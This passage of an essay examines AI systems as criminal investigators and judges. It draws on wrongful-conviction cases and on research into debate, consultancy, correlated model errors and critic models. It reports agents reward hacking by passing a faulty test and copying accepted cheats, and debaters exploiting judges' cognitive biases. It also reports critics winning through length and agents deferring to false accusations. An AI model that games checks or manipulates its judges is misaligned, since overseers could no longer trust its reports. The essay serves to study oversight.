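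More investigation does not prevent over-trust. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps, although those may have been the harder tasks. The wording of the note mattered more. A flat assertion had far more effect than a request to check for a fault, and "definitely" had more than "might". Claims of failure in the notes also did more damage than claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks, much as an initial belief in guilt sways police officers more than a belief in innocence.

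The most effective remedy was also the simplest, a line telling the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should decide from the evidence. This reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note turned wrong from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each point hardly helped, since the note still turned 16% of correct verdicts wrong. A stricter procedure would make the judge record a verdict before seeing any note, as fingerprint examiners do under linear sequential unmasking, but Brown and colleagues did not try this.

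### Human and machine weaknesses compared

An AI investigator would not be tired at one in the morning, when the custody judges at Boulogne were sometimes still working. It would not be about to move to Paris, and it would have no reputation to lose by dropping a suspect. But it might have something like a career stake if developers trained it by rewarding answers that pleased an assessor. Brown and colleagues cite research in which this kind of reward-seeking grew during training.

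A language model's greatest advantage is probably that people can run it again. Nobody could make the Schiedam detectives forget Kees B.'s confessions, but a fresh copy of a model can read the file without them, or read the same statements in a different order. If its conclusion changes with the order, the evidence in the file does not settle the question. But reruns cannot restore evidence that questioning has already altered, such as Janet Jessop's memory of when she got home. They also have to vary whatever might be misleading the model. Taking the majority of three verdicts did not protect the AI judges, because all three runs included the false note.

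An agent can also keep a complete log of what it searched for, opened and ignored. Such a log would have shown that nobody had searched the Schiedam team's database of possible suspects. A model's written reasons are less dependable than a log, since research has found that they often don't match what produced its answer. Engineers can sometimes reduce bias more directly by adjusting activity inside a model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues reduced biased responses by 26% to 32% this way in two models, though it also harmed other abilities in one of them.

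The same ease of copying makes mistakes more dangerous. France's investigating judges each had their own habits, so a suspect's fate depended partly on which judge took the case. If one model did all their work and tended to trust witnesses too much when they agreed, that fault would affect every case in which several accusers had heard each other's stories. A second copy of the model would probably share the fault, though several different models arguing with each other might do better. But once somebody found the fault, the authorities could correct it everywhere and search for the cases it had affected, which is almost impossible with a human judge's habits.

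Deference to whoever commissions the work may be harder to fix. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents accepted false accusations that they had made a mistake and damaged correct work, even when they recognised the evidence that the work was correct. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a similar finding, that larger models defer more to false legal information that appears authoritative. This is the only evidence here from legal material, and it is thin.

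An investigating judge can reject the theory of the prosecutor who asked for the inquiry, but an agent might receive that theory as part of its instructions. If those instructions had included Lesigne's statement that the Outreau network was a known fact, the statement would have combined a flat assertion, complete certainty and an authoritative source, the features that most strongly swayed the AI judges.

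## Whether AI systems can supply their own opposition

An agent that has received its commissioner's theory as an instruction needs something to challenge that theory. The cheapest way to provide this is to tell the model to criticise its own work. A developer can also assign two copies of a model to opposite sides, have models from different companies argue, or give a separate model its own budget to search for evidence.

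Self-criticism alone provides weak opposition. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct a mistake when it seems to come from someone else but miss the same mistake in their own answer. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averages 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" to the answer reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could find most of the mistakes when prompted to check. Giving a draft to a fresh copy of the model and presenting it as someone else's work should therefore help, but the copy will still share any misconceptions that caused the mistake.

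### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge, human or machine, chooses between them. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In most experiments the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A court that reads one investigator's file is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this judge's position is also much like that of anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

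The early results favoured debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters and advisers could read. Software checked whether quotations from the stories were genuine.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
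| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with only models as judges. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, on all nine. But it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In another test, the adviser chose which answer to defend, which is closer to the position of an investigator who sincerely believes a theory. The adviser then convinced the judge as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers.

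More recent results are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose obscure scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it. The judges had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is still not much better than guessing. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance.

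*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. Adding a critic to code and logic tasks helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

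### Debating detective stories

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had blamed most. In one story, a quarterback goes missing because his mother, who thinks football is dangerous, has locked him in at home. The rival theory is that he faked his disappearance.

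Each side described the scene, made its accusation and rebutted the other side's, using only facts from the story. The researchers wrote one plain debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases: anchoring on early information, preferring longer arguments, overlooking logical fallacies, and trusting technical jargon. They did this for each side in two versions, which made 68 debates in all.

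Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of judges could tell which side was using such a tactic. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time.

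Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Overall accuracy was about 52%, close to chance. The speaking order was fixed for each story, so the two stories in which the correct debater spoke first may have been easier. But the first speaker won about six in ten debates whether right or wrong, so an advantage from speaking first seems more likely.

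The study shows that a judge of AI debates can be a weak safeguard. It does not show that debate is worse than relying on a single adviser, because no judge heard a single adviser use the same tactics unopposed. The researchers also told the models to use the tactics, and kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so ordinary debaters might use such tactics less often or less well. More usefully for investigators, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

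### How independent two models are

An opponent is most useful when it notices what the investigator missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

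Current models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

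n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Adding weaker models can make a panel more varied, but this helps little if they make too many mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But on their main set of questions, the three leading models still voted more accurately than all eleven together.

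A majority vote can also reject the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. An investigator would do better to check a lone dissenting answer than to outvote it.

### Whether arguing adds anything to voting

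Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of using several copies of a model from the effect of letting them debate. The debates had no outside judge, and the copies revised their answers after reading each other's. Across seven sets of questions, a single copy of one small model averaged 72% correct. Five copies averaged 74% with the best form of debate and 77% when they voted without debating. The ranking was the same for a second small model.

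They explain this mathematically. Suppose a copy starts out 60% sure of the right answer, as if it had seen three votes for it and two for the wrong one. It then reads five answers from copies like itself. On average, three will be right and two wrong, which brings the total to six votes to four, still 60%. In a particular debate, all five might be right, raising its belief to 80%, or only one might be, lowering it to 40%. These changes cancel out on average, and mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

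A vote does better because it amplifies whichever way the copies lean. If each of five copies is independently 60% likely to be right, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each is 60% likely to be wrong, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. A vote among copies therefore doesn't protect against mistakes the model tends to make, which are the ones an opponent should catch. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and others, who prove that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions.

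Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of models working together. The communicating systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines given similar resources, such as repeated answers from models that did not communicate. He also proved that if every participant has the same evidence, discussion cannot add information about the answer. Discussion might still help a model notice something it had overlooked, but more time to think alone might do the same.

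Telling a model to disagree changes what it writes more than what it concludes. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models discussed political and social questions. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when given friendly instructions, but in only 10% to 19% when given hostile ones. Yet in every set-up, more than 90% of final answers matched the initial ones. These were matters of opinion, so keeping an answer was not necessarily a mistake, but the result resembles those of the human experiments with assigned devil's advocates.

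### Learning the investigator's shortcuts

A critic that works alongside an investigator may also pick up the investigator's habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those in a team whose shared record showed that a check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

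An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. However, when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Timing matters in both cases, although Burgaud's grouped confrontations were legal and these cheats were not. An objection to a method is probably more likely to succeed before a reviewer approves the method than afterwards. Vaid's results also suggest giving each case a fresh critic, because agents that took over with only a predecessor's notes were not much more likely to cheat on a new problem. The choice of model matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

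### The case for an internal opponent

The best argument for an internal AI opponent is that many suspects have no effective advocate. Sandrine Lavier and François Mourmand, for example, faced detention hearings without a lawyer. An AI critic could read the whole file before every such hearing, even late at night, for a tiny fraction of a lawyer's fee. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a single critique might provide most of the benefit.

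An AI critic could also start early. If it had received, the same evening, a recording of the detectives' conversation with the Jessops about the kitchen clock, it could have requested that a different officer interview the family again, weeks before the police arrested Guy Paul Morin. It also would not depend on the detectives' goodwill, whereas a Dutch critic from the same profession may.

The objection is that an investigator and a critic built from the same model share the same training, and usually the same case file and owner. Shared ownership is the most neglected of these problems. A police force that runs both systems can change the critic's instructions or replace it with a milder one. It may do so in good faith, because a critic that delays a hundred sound cases and rescues one innocent suspect may look like bad software. Neither system represents the accused, who cannot instruct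 it, dismiss it or tell it anything in confidence.

### What could be built in

A real opponent has its own information, and this is the easiest of its advantages to reproduce. *Tool-MAD* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which one debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system for labour law, requires its advocates to argue from a shared record of evidence, which should make their claims easier to check. An investigation could combine the two by letting the critic search independently and then requiring it to add everything it finds to the shared record, including evidence against the suspect.

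Giving AI systems separate evidence does not guarantee that they will combine it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example in which three people each see one coin toss and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the tosses does not help, but knowing all three gives the answer. In his experiment, models that each held part of the evidence did worse after debating than random guessing among the four answers. Some information also exists only in the suspect's memory. Pierre Martel knew where he had been on Mother's Day, but a suspect would be unwise to confide in software that belongs to the police.

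Developers can imitate an interest in the outcome by rewarding a critic for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack its own solutions before a weaker judge. The critic lost whatever share of the judge's votes the solver won. When trained without the critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. So a critic can share all its training with the other side and still be useful. But in early trials without word limits, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. It was rewarded for persuading the judge, which is different from having an interest in keeping an innocent person out of prison.

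Software could provide part of the power to demand investigation. It could prevent a case from being closed until somebody had carried out the critic's request or recorded a reason for refusing it. In Schiedam, this could have forced a written answer to the scientists' proposal for more DNA tests. The law would have to specify who rules on a refusal, and it should not be the investigator, who had that role at Outreau.

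An appeal to someone else cannot be built into the model. An internal critic can write an appeal, but a court outside the investigating organisation has to accept it, and the accused must have the right to appeal even when the critic raises no objection. The critic is useful as an early check, provided that the defence receives its complete record, including the requests the critic dropped, but it should not replace the defence.

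A public defender's office could run the same kind of model for the accused, under the lawyer's duty of confidentiality and with its own budget for searches. That model would probably share many errors with the police's model, but the suspect could give it their account in private, and the police could not switch it off.
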